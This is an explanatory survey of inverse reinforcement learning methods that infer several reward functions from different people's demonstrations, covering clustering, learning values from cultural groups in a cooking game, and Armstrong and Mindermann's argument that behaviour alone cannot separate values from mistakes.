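The predictions settle at about 75% and 25%. If both clusters had started with the same prediction, the program would have given each driver a 50% chance of belonging to either. It would then have fitted both clusters to the same data and never separated them.

The method also needs several choices from each driver, because one trip per driver cannot show whether drivers have different preferences or no preference at all. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues could group single trajectories because each contained many actions. They grouped trajectories rather than people because the same driver may drive carefully to the shop one day and rush to a meeting the next.

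### Puddles and a simulated highway

The researchers first tried the method on a grid of 25 squares with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert always walked around the puddles, and the other ignored them. The program received 12 unlabelled trajectories, five from one expert and seven from the other, and sorted them into five clusters. After ten rounds, two clusters had distinct policies and the other three had copies of them. The program placed every clear-cut trajectory correctly and split the ambiguous ones between clusters. The researchers still had to work out by hand which cluster belonged to which expert.

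They then used a highway simulator like Abbeel and Ng's. One person drove in four styles. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, while "Student" avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road. "Demolition" hit every car and stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and did not mind leaving it. The features were speed, collisions and visits off the road, and the program had six clusters.

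The program uses the clusters to help a new driver. It computes the probability that the driver belongs to each cluster, averages the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and plans for the average. In the two-driver example, the average after one fast trip is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (1, −2) = (1, −0.54), so the program recommends the fast trip. But 27% of hurried drivers would make a careful first trip and get the wrong recommendation. After five trips, the chance of this error falls to about 12%.

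Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on a new recording in the "Student" style. Their program, which sorted the earlier recordings into groups, earned more of the Student's reward than a learner that used only the new recording. A learner that pooled all the recordings as if they came from a single expert did worst. The test covered only one style, however, and one person produced all four styles by following descriptions, so they were probably easier to separate than the habits of four real drivers.

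Averaging rewards also assumes that a unit of reward means the same in every cluster. But more consistent drivers have larger reward weights, so a cluster of them would influence the average more than it would based on its probability alone.

### One reward each, or an open number of groups

Bayesian multi-task IRL, also from 2011, does not use groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a method in which each trajectory has its own reward function and all the reward functions share a prior, an assumption about which rewards are likely before any data arrive.

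The prior matters most for people with little data. After a single fast trip, the best-fitting reward without a prior would predict that the driver always takes the fast trip. Suppose instead that the prior for the fast trip's advantage over the careful one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit across drivers. The most probable reward then predicts 60% fast trips after one fast trip, and 71% after eight fast trips out of ten. Such a prior suits a population whose members differ by degree, but if the population consists of a few distinct types, the method doesn't make use of that.

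Clustering usually requires the engineer to choose K, the number of clusters. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed this choice by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters. When the program assigns a trajectory, each existing cluster starts with a probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, and a new cluster starts with a probability proportional to a constant α. If two clusters hold six and four trajectories and α is 1, the probabilities are 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11. The program then multiplies each probability by how likely the trajectory is under that cluster's reward, so an unusual trajectory can start a new cluster. A larger α makes new clusters more likely, so the engineer still influences the number of clusters by choosing α.

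Choi and Kim kept the reward as a weighted sum of features, but Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the sum with a two-part neural network. A shared base turns the state's features into a new list of features, from which a small separate network for each cluster computes a reward. Every demonstration helps train the base, so a small cluster's reward does not depend only on its few members. The program adds and removes clusters as it works through the trajectories. The clusters are harder to interpret because nobody can compare two of them by reading a table of weights, as one could with Abbeel and Ng's driving styles.

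### New people as mixtures of known strategies

These methods need all the demonstrations at the start, but a household robot receives them from one user at a time. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLAIR, a system designed for this situation. It keeps a small library of strategies, each with its own policy and reward, along with a task reward shared by all users.

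FLAIR first tries to imitate a new demonstration by blending the policies in its library. It generates random sets of blending weights, runs the robot with each, and keeps the set that comes closest to the demonstration. If the match is good enough, FLAIR stores only the weights. Otherwise it trains a new strategy, which it adds to the library if it matches the demonstration better than the blend did. Someone whose table tennis stroke lies between a topspin and a slice therefore doesn't need a separate model.

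In three simulated control tasks, Chen and colleagues found that blending needed on average 78% fewer practice runs than training a new policy to the same standard. They also gave FLAIR 100 demonstrations made from five basic policies and 95 random blends of these. It ended with 17, 10 and 6 strategies in the three tasks. Each library was much smaller than the number of demonstrations, but larger than necessary.

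The researchers also tested FLAIR with people. One person taught a robot arm four table tennis strokes. Then 28 others each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times. Each participant watched the robot play with FLAIR's best blend, with a policy trained from scratch on their own demonstrations, and with a deliberately bad blend, in random order.

| Robot's policy | Task score | Score for matching the user's style |
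|---|---|---|
| Best blend | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Worst blend | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best blend was significantly better than both alternatives on both scores. This is stronger evidence of personalisation than a simulation can provide, because the people whose style the robot copied judged it themselves. But they judged how it hit a ball, which is a fairly modest kind of preference.

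FLAIR blends actions, whereas Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average rewards, and the difference matters when strategies conflict. If one driver swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, the average of their actions leads straight into it, but a planner using the average of their rewards would still avoid it. Chen and colleagues also warn that if the first users are too similar, the library may not be varied enough to represent later ones.

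### Grouping by behaviour before fitting any reward

In EM, a poor reward leads to poor sorting, which leads to a poor reward in the next round. If the result is bad, it can be hard to tell which step failed. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) separated the two steps in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, CoMI-IRL, first groups trajectories by similarity of behaviour, then learns one reward for each group.

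A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, which are treated as coordinates. During training, the program passes each trajectory through the network twice, with small random disturbances, and adjusts the network so that the two results land close together and far from other trajectories. It likewise trains the network to place short segments of a trajectory near the whole. The program then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the links form separate groups, these are the clusters. If everything is connected, a standard algorithm looks for densely linked communities. Nobody specifies the number of clusters.

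Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. Two were arms with six possible goals, and three were walking or hopping machines whose goals were to move forward, move backward or stay balanced. The demonstrators were trained policies, with 100 demonstrations for each goal. The main comparison was with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 method that learns groups and behaviour together and needs both the number of groups and a few labelled examples. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the groups found match the true groups.

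| Robot | True groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | Ess-InfoGAIL, twice the number | Neighbour links on raw data | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL's score also fell when it had too few groups. With three groups for the six goals, it scored 0.53 on Reacher and 0.74 on Pusher, because trajectories with other goals ended up in those three groups. On Pusher, the learned behaviour collapsed whenever the number of groups was wrong.

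CoMI-IRL's rewards were also closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL's on every robot except Reacher. But better groups did not reliably lead to better rewards. On the four robots other than Reacher, rewards learned from groups made by simply linking neighbours in the raw data were not significantly further from the truth than CoMI-IRL's, even for Walker, where CoMI-IRL's grouping was much better.

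The researchers also tried a nonparametric Bayesian method that infers the number of groups. It scored zero on four of the five robots, and on Reacher and Hopper it put everything in one group. But they tested a simplified version without planning, because they estimated that the full version would need about 50 hours for each round of sampling. CoMI-IRL took about two hours in total. The result shows how hard it is to scale such methods to continuous movement, but it is little evidence of how well they work on the small problems they were made for.

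Grouping by behaviour can separate people who share a goal but face different circumstances. The cautious driver in the earlier example takes the fast trip because roadworks block the careful one. A method that sorts by behaviour alone would put this person with the hurried drivers, while a method that sorts by reward can take the roadworks into account and recognise a cautious driver. These experiments could not reveal this disadvantage because all the demonstrators within each of Mone and colleagues' tasks faced the same environment. Similar behaviour was therefore a much better sign of a shared goal than it would be in a city.

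### Students and hospital patients

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied EM to records of real students using an online probability tutor. Before each problem, the students decided whether to solve it alone, solve it with the tutor, or watch the tutor solve it. From 128 students over two semesters, Islam selected the 53 whose test results rose to a higher band or stayed in the highest, and treated their choices as expert demonstrations.

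The program kept the two alternating steps but described each moment with 142 features. Its second step learned a policy from records alone, without running it on new students. Islam compared this with the same method using a single cluster, then repeated the comparison on clinicians' decisions in three hospital datasets about septic shock. Higher F1 and AUC scores mean that a model predicts the next decision better.

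| Data | F1, one cluster | F1, several clusters | AUC, one cluster | AUC, several clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, both semesters mixed | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| Students, trained on one semester and tested on the next | 0.656 | 0.740 | 0.789 | 0.871 |
| Hospital, MIMIC-III | 0.634 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.779 |
| Hospital, CCHS | 0.631 | 0.607 | 0.553 | 0.605 |
| Hospital, Mayo | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.597 |

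The test on the next semester is the most convincing, because clusters from 24 students helped predict the decisions of 29 others. The hospital results are mixed. Islam suggests that clustering helped most on MIMIC-III because the other two datasets are about a tenth its size, which leaves less data for each cluster.

The meaning of the clusters is less clear. Combining both semesters gave four clusters, of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students, which did not differ significantly in test results, learning gains or time spent. Islam interprets them as different reward functions, but the program returns a policy for each cluster, not a list of weights that a teacher could read. The results show that students had different habits, but they do not establish whether students also wanted different things.

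Islam found evidence that one reward per student may not be enough either. A student might ask for help early in a session and work alone later. THEMES, another program in the dissertation, divides each session into stretches and clusters those, so a student can move between groups during a session. It predicted decisions better than clustering whole sessions did.

The dissertation also includes a classroom trial with 104 students, in which a learned policy stepped in when a student's choice differed from its own. Students taught with this policy scored higher on the final test than those whose tutor chose the format of each problem without adapting to the student. But the policy came from the single-cluster method, so the trial isn't evidence for grouping.

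### Equally good fits with different groups

EM improves its starting guess but may settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) measured how much this worsens results in a grid world where simulated travellers each preferred one of three kinds of ground. They ran EM from random starting points and from one found by clustering the trajectories' feature totals. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, and lower is better.

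| Starting point | Misfit to new data | Sorting error | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clustered features | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels given | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

A random start fitted the data almost as well, but it made four times as many sorting errors by this measure and lost nearly twice as much reward. Real demonstrations have no true labels, so an engineer can only check how well the model fits the data and could easily accept the wrong groups. Clustering the features first did as well as having the labels, though the three types of traveller were easy to tell apart in this world.

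Snoswell and colleagues then studied taxi trips in Porto, where a separate statistical method suggested about three clusters. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers fell into a group that favoured roads with higher speed limits. The others differed in the parts of the city and types of road they preferred. Both starting points gave similar fits and largely similar rewards. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not confirm that the groups are right, because nobody knows the drivers' true goals.

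### What the members of a group share

The Porto study also shows that a group can easily reflect something other than its members' values. Snoswell and colleagues note that a taxi driver may choose a route because the passenger asked for the cheapest or quickest. Drivers grouped together for taking quick routes might therefore have had impatient passengers. A navigation system that used this grouping to personalise its advice would recommend routes based on the passengers' preferences, even when the driver was going home.

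In Mone and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the arm had six goals, but CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, two for each goal. The elbow bent upwards in one cluster of each pair and downwards in the other. The true reward depended only on the distance from the fingertip to the target, but the rewards learned from the separate clusters also penalised the other elbow position. They were further from the true reward than those Ess-InfoGAIL learned with six groups (0.71 against 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match). Taking the higher of the two rewards for each goal reduced CoMI-IRL's figure to 0.54.

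The researchers present the finer division as an advantage, because a user can now choose the elbow position. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but if the system were grouping people by their values, the same result would mean it had treated a habit as a value. The system could correct that mistake only because the researchers knew which clusters belonged together.

EM would make a similar mistake with the three cautious drivers who took the fast trip because of inexperience, a false belief or roadworks. Given the recorded features, it would group all three with the hurried drivers. Clustering by named values such as safety, which a later section covers, at least gives people a description of their group that they can dispute.

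### People who fit no group

EM's sorting step gives each person probabilities of belonging to the available clusters, and these always add up to 1, even if no cluster fits that person well. Suppose a driver has weights of (1, −6) because of a bad accident, and takes the careful trip all ten times. With only the cautious and hurried clusters available, EM assigns a 99.995% probability that this driver is cautious. On a new day, the fast trip offers five units of progress with one close pass, or (5, 1), and the careful trip is still (2, 0). The cautious weights of (1, −2) favour the fast trip by one unit, but the driver's own weights favour the careful trip by three.

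The 99.995% means only that the cautious cluster fits far better than the hurried one. The cautious cluster may still fit poorly, since a cautious driver would take ten careful trips in a row only about 4% of the time. Some of the later methods check for poor fit. FLAIR considers a new strategy when no blend comes close enough, and CoMI-IRL sets aside new trajectories that lie too far from every known cluster. The Dirichlet process reserves some probability for a new cluster.

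However, a new cluster needs data, and unusual people provide little. When Islam's program sorted the 24 students of the first semester, two of its five clusters had only two members each. A reward or policy based on two people may describe them well, or only what they happened to do that week. In such cases, the system would probably learn more by asking them.

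## Altruism in a cooking game: one reward function per cultural group

Researchers can sort demonstrators by how they describe their own backgrounds, instead of having a program find the groups. Oliveira, Li and colleagues did this with players of a cooking game in *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025). They argue that no single moral code suits every culture, and that an AI system should learn the values of the community around it by watching, as a child does. To test the idea, they learned one reward function from White Americans and another from Latino Americans, then compared how much each favoured helping someone else.

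### Two kitchens and a bridge

The game was a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about cooking against the clock. In each 60-second round, two chefs worked in adjoining kitchens and had separate scores. A chef earned 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, filling a bowl with the soup and delivering it. The chef on the right had to walk much further to fetch onions. The chef on the left could help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup.

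The researchers recruited 300 US residents online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They paid each participant two dollars, whatever the score. Everyone played three rounds with a partner, not knowing it was a bot. In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easier kitchen, and the bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they swapped sides, and the bot left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but never for the rest.

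In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). In round 3, participants whom the bot had helped shared about twice as much as in round 1, while the others shared about the same as before. Latino participants still tended to share more than White participants, but the difference was statistically significant only in round 1.

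### Learning a reward from onion deliveries

Oliveira and colleagues used only round 1 for training. They cut the recordings into trajectories, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player dropped it on the bridge or in the pot. Of the 2,958 trajectories, 476 ended at the bridge. The researchers learned one reward from the Latino players' trajectories and one from the White players'. For comparison, they also learned a reward from a fully altruistic agent that shared every onion and another from a non-altruistic agent that shared none.

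The study used maximum entropy IRL, as the Pittsburgh taxi study did, but computed the reward with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. The network takes 18 numbers that describe the current state, passes them through a hidden layer of 200 units and returns a reward. Training compares observed behaviour with expected behaviour, as in the taxi model, but does so by counting visits to each state. It then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for the adjusted reward, and the cycle repeats.

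The 18 numbers come from nine features:

| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store | 2 |
| Position relative to the bridge | 2 |
| Position relative to the stove | 2 |
| Direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove, carrying an onion | 4 |
| Onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Onions in the pot | 1 |
| Agent has an onion | 1 |
| Other agent has an onion | 1 |

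The researchers chose these features for this game and refined them based on the training results. Four of them mark progress towards the player's own stove, but none marks progress towards the bridge. The features also leave out the bot's calls for help, the two scores and the time remaining, all of which players could see on the screen. A player who helped only when asked, or only when comfortably ahead, would therefore look like someone who helped at random.

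The learned rewards seem reasonable. Both groups' rewards put a high value on onions in the pot, which is the goal of the game. The Latino group's reward put a higher value on an onion being on the bridge and on the other chef having an onion than the White group's reward did.

Oliveira and colleagues present this readability as a major advantage. A user or administrator could check the value of "other agent has onion" periodically as the system kept learning, or after someone reported a problem. That would be much harder with a neural network of billions of parameters. The researchers would like future systems to learn their own features, but warn that these may be hard to interpret.

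Their own reward is a little harder to interpret than the list of features suggests. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the feature weights fully specified the reward. Here, the network's hidden layer allows an onion on the bridge to be worth more in some states than in others, so a single value for each feature only summarizes what the network computes.

### More generous in every kitchen

To compare the rewards, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio. They took a trajectory that ended with sharing an onion and one that ended with cooking it, rescaled the rewards along each, and averaged them over the steps:

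sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

For example, if the averages were 0.6 for sharing and 0.8 for cooking, the ratio would be 0.75. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino reward, the White reward and the non-altruistic agent. The non-altruistic agent's ratio was still above zero because both kinds of trajectory include rewarded steps such as carrying an onion.

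The researchers then applied the same rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino reward produced the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both rewards produced fairly high ratios in the three kitchens where sharing took fewer steps.

This shows that the order of the two groups stays the same when the layout changes, as one would hope from a reward. But the sharing ratio measures what the reward favours, not how many onions the agent gives away. An agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises its total reward, not its average per step, so a higher ratio doesn't guarantee that it will share more often. According to the University of Washington's announcement of the study, the agent trained on Latino players did give away more onions. The comparison in the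 new kitchens was between agents, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved the same way there.

### From onions to money

The most ambitious test applied the rewards to a task that didn't involve cooking. A richer agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer one with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 unit, or occasionally 2, and the richer agent decides whether to donate 1 unit. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the richer agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer one receives only 2. On average, the poorer agent earns only about 0.25 units per step. The richer one earns 1.25 and spends 1.2 on expenses, so it can't donate much for long without risking running out of money.

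None of the 18 numbers applies to this task, so the researchers translated two features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The agent kept the values learned from the game, and the researchers added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

| Source of the reward | Value of the other agent having money | Value of having money itself | Highest risk of running out worth taking |
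|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic agent | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| White players | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic agent | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column uses a simplified calculation to show what the values imply. Suppose a donation would keep the other agent from running out of money for one more step, but might leave the donor with none for one step. A donor that runs out would lose 2 units of reward, its usual 1 plus a penalty of 1. Donating is then worthwhile if the value of helping is more than twice the probability of running out.

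The agent with the reward learned from the Latino group donated more often than the agent with the reward learned from the White group. Both agents tended to donate more when they had plenty and the other agent had little. The pattern held when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the probability of large expenses.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers matched features of the game to the new task. An onion in the pot is one that the player has already used, so "agent has onion" might seem a closer match for having money in hand. They also left out "onion on bridge", the feature most directly connected with giving. With the two features chosen, the groups' agents differed only in one number, 0.27 against 0.08, so it is no surprise that the agent with the larger number gave more. The experiment shows that a learned value can guide decisions in a new task if a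 person specifies which features correspond, but not that the agent can recognise generosity by itself. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the association by hand and that hand-made features can introduce bias.

They also address the objection that simple imitation would produce an agent with each group's average behaviour too. They agree that it would in the original game, but argue that imitation would not extend beyond that game, whereas a reward attached to features can apply wherever those features recur, possibly in a more abstract form. IRL has the same advantage when a city closes a bridge. But the study did not include an imitation learner, so it can't show how much the reward helped in the new kitchens. In the donation task, an imitation learner would have had no donations to copy. However, even a crude rule, such as donating in proportion to each group's onions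 per soup, would also have made the Latino agent more generous.

A better test would check whether Latino people donate more than White people in the same task. Oliveira and colleagues propose this test and say that an agent whose predictions failed would be culturally misaligned. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard economic game of trust differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the description of a game can change how generously people play, values learned from a cooking game may not carry over to decisions about money.

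### What a group average says about its members

The two groups' averages differ, but the amounts their members shared overlap heavily. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), Oliveira, Li and colleagues reported a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The real distributions must be more lopsided than a bell curve, because in both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average and nobody can share fewer than zero onions. Many players probably shared little or nothing, while a few shared a lot.

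The earlier version also reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Judging by the published test statistic, whether a participant was Latino or White accounts for about 4% by itself. An assistant that predicted each player's sharing from their group's average would have a typical error only about 2% smaller than one that used a single average for all 300 people. An assistant that shared onions on behalf of every Latino player at the group's average rate would give away too many for those who rarely share and too few for those who often do.

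Some of the difference between the groups may not be cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and the study's supplement reports that men shared more than women in round 1. The Latino group still shared significantly more after the researchers accounted for gender. But they trained the agents on the groups as recruited, so the values of 0.27 and 0.08 partly reflect the different proportions of men and women.

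Oliveira and colleagues say that their agents learn a group's average behaviour, which may be enough for some purposes. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's announcement that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before releasing it where that culture is prevalent. As a default that people can change, this could be better than a single setting for the whole world. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) adds that the researchers want systems to recognise context and not to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. However, a system that chooses someone's reward function by their declared background does categorise them, and it needs a way to learn that a particular person differs from their group.

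Language models show how easily this can go wrong. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models profiles of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For each person, the models received details such as age, education and occupation, and were asked 55 of the survey's questions. The profiles improved the average match with people's real answers for five of the models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation rose from 0.34 without a profile to 0.61 with one.

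The researchers then checked how often each model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Answers from other members of the group were closer about 50% of the time. With profiles, the rate was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the best average match. This is not very surprising, because the group's typical answer is often the best guess when a model has only a profile. But it means a model can score better on average while capturing less of what makes each person different.

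Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations that mentioned the same details in passing. GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32%, but its match with people's real answers also fell, to slightly below its level with no information about them. Its answers had moved away from the group's without coming closer to the person's. A system therefore needs evidence about the individual as well as a way to avoid stereotypes.

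A person's own choices can provide that evidence. In *CIDER* (2026), a study of what people are willing to disclose in different situations, a language model predicted each person's limits from their earlier choices. Its prediction was closer to the person's actual limit than the other users' average was in 68% of 636 cases, and further away in 28%. The average was closer often enough to be a useful starting point for a new user.

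### A value, a habit or a response to the partner

Even for a single player, the number of shared onions is ambiguous. A player might share because they care how the other chef does, because they were asked, or because the game seems to expect it. A player who doesn't share might not care, or might still be following the routine from the tutorial, which required everyone to practise taking ingredients to the stove and delivering soup. The measure also depends on speed, because it divides onions shared by soups delivered. A player who shares one onion scores 0.5 after delivering two soups but 0.25 after four.

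The change between rounds 1 and 3 suggests that a partner's behavior strongly affects how much people share. Across all participants, the average in round 1 was about 0.18 onions per soup. If the players whom the bot later helped started near that level, their sharing rose by about 0.18 when it doubled, which is more than the 0.10 difference between the two cultural groups. Practice alone doesn't explain the increase, because the players who received no help did not share more. The bot's help might have made people feel grateful, set an example or shown them how useful the bridge could be.

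A reward learned from round 3 would therefore have put a different value on helping, even though the players and their backgrounds were the same. The group difference was no longer significant after round 1, but this is weaker evidence for the same point. The difference may have shrunk, or the bot's behaviour in round 2 may have made sharing more variable and the difference harder to detect.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions towards the other chef. They also note that players who shared gave up only points in a game with no prize money, and that the cultural difference might change if helping cost them money.

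Research on a simpler game suggests that many people don't have one fixed level of generosity. In a public goods game, each player gets some money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in such games. They note that differences in how much players care about others can explain what players give in the first round, but not how much their giving goes up and down afterwards.

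The researchers first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. They then applied a form of IRL in which a player can switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention, each with its own reward. About 21% of the players were "Switchers", who changed intention often. Earlier studies had typically labeled such people "confused" or "other". A single reward fitted to all of a Switcher's play would describe a moderately generous person, while one fitted to a single round would reflect whichever intention the player had at the time. The onion study used one minute of each person's play as training data.

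Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out what observations would separate concern for others from a person's other motives. In their model for two players, the first player's reward is

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁r₂

Here r₁ is what the player wants for themselves, r₂ is what the partner wants, and λ₁ is the player's level of altruism. This level is zero for a player who ignores the partner, positive for one who wants to help and negative for one who wants to do harm. One player may enjoy putting onions on the bridge, which is part of r₁, while another wants the partner to succeed and so has a positive λ₁. The two may behave identically when the partner always needs onions, but only the first would keep sharing with a partner who has plenty.

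Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that a player's altruism and own reward r can both be recovered, apart from a constant in r, by observing the player in two groups that are different enough. They tested this in a simulated kitchen also based on Overcooked, where three chefs worked in pairs. Their method estimated altruism with an error of 0.008 using demonstrations from all three pairs and 0.076 using the same number from only one pair, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing. For the chefs' own rewards, the errors were 0.016 and 0.225.

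The distinction matters for building helpful agents. An older method that learned from only one pair mixed up the two parts of the reward. When the researchers used its estimates to build increasingly altruistic partners, the chefs working with those partners were no better off, and sometimes worse off.

Oliveira and colleagues' participants all played round 1 with the same kind of bot, so the data contain no such contrast between partners. Adding round 3 would not be enough to apply the theorem, because the theorem assumes that a person is equally altruistic with every partner, and the players who shared twice as much after receiving help may not fit that assumption. To test it, researchers would need to observe the same people with several partners, some helpful and some not, and allow λ to depend on how each partner had treated them.

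## When a difference in values looks like a difference in skill

Suppose a driver chooses repeatedly between the fast trip, with features (3, 1), and the careful trip, (2, 0), and takes the fast one 55% of the time. Perhaps the driver cares only about progress but chooses erratically. Or perhaps the driver is as consistent as other people but dislikes close passes almost as much as they like progress, so the two trips are nearly equal. The Boltzmann rule can express both explanations with one more number, the driver's rationality β:

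P(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(fast) − R(careful))))

The driver chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the better trip more reliably as β grows. The earlier driving examples all had β = 1.

| Explanation | Weights | Rationality | Share of fast trips | Value of one more unit of progress with two more close passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic driver | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 55% | +1 |
| Ambivalent driver | (1, −0.8) | 1 | 55% | −0.6 |

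The last column describes a new route that an assistant might find. The assistant should accept it for the erratic driver and refuse it for the ambivalent one.

Averaging the two explanations can favor accepting or refusing, depending on how rewards are scaled. If both are equally likely and a unit of progress is worth the same in each, accepting gains 0.2 units on average. But if the assistant measures rewards by how strongly they influence choices, which means multiplying them by β, the two values become +0.2 and −0.6. Their average is −0.2, so the assistant should refuse.

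### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The problem is much worse when errors can take any form. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

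Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that a person's behaviour by itself rules out no reward function. For any reward R, a planner that ignores its input and always produces the person's policy π is compatible with R. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, although it can reduce the ambiguity of rewards for a rational demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

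Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair is right. Here, a pair is simpler if a shorter computer program can produce it. Applying p to R in any compatible pair yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra instructions can turn the policy into a compatible pair in at least three ways, so all three pairs are close to the simplest possible. The table shows them for a driver who always takes the careful trip.

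| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 everywhere | The driver wants nothing, so any trip will do |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver is always right, so copy them |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver is always wrong, so do something else |

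All three are therefore among the simplest explanations of the driver's behaviour, and none is any use to an assistant.

Another pair, (−p, −R), is almost as simple as the true pair, (p, R). The planner −p does for any reward what p would do for its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R, and the program needs only two extra minus signs. So if a driver avoids close passes because they dislike them, an almost equally simple explanation is that they love close passes but are so bad at getting them that they avoid them just as reliably.

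Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the twin alone shows that simplicity can't identify the true reward. The results assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short, which is a mild requirement. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't avoid the problem.

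### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to solve this problem by adding normative assumptions about people's rewards or planners, which no amount of observation could supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

IRL methods make such assumptions too. The Boltzmann rule, for example, implies that errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. Even weak assumptions exclude the strangest explanations. If we assume people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out a driver who loves close passes but always avoids them. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of progress and close passes, it usually can't reward "whatever the driver does". The theorem is therefore a strong argument against trying to infer values without assumptions,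 but a weaker one against IRL in general.

Choosing whose assumptions to use is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when someone divides behaviour into values and errors, the division also contains information about that person. For example, an engineer who thinks close passes are trivial could easily regard a cautious driver as irrational.

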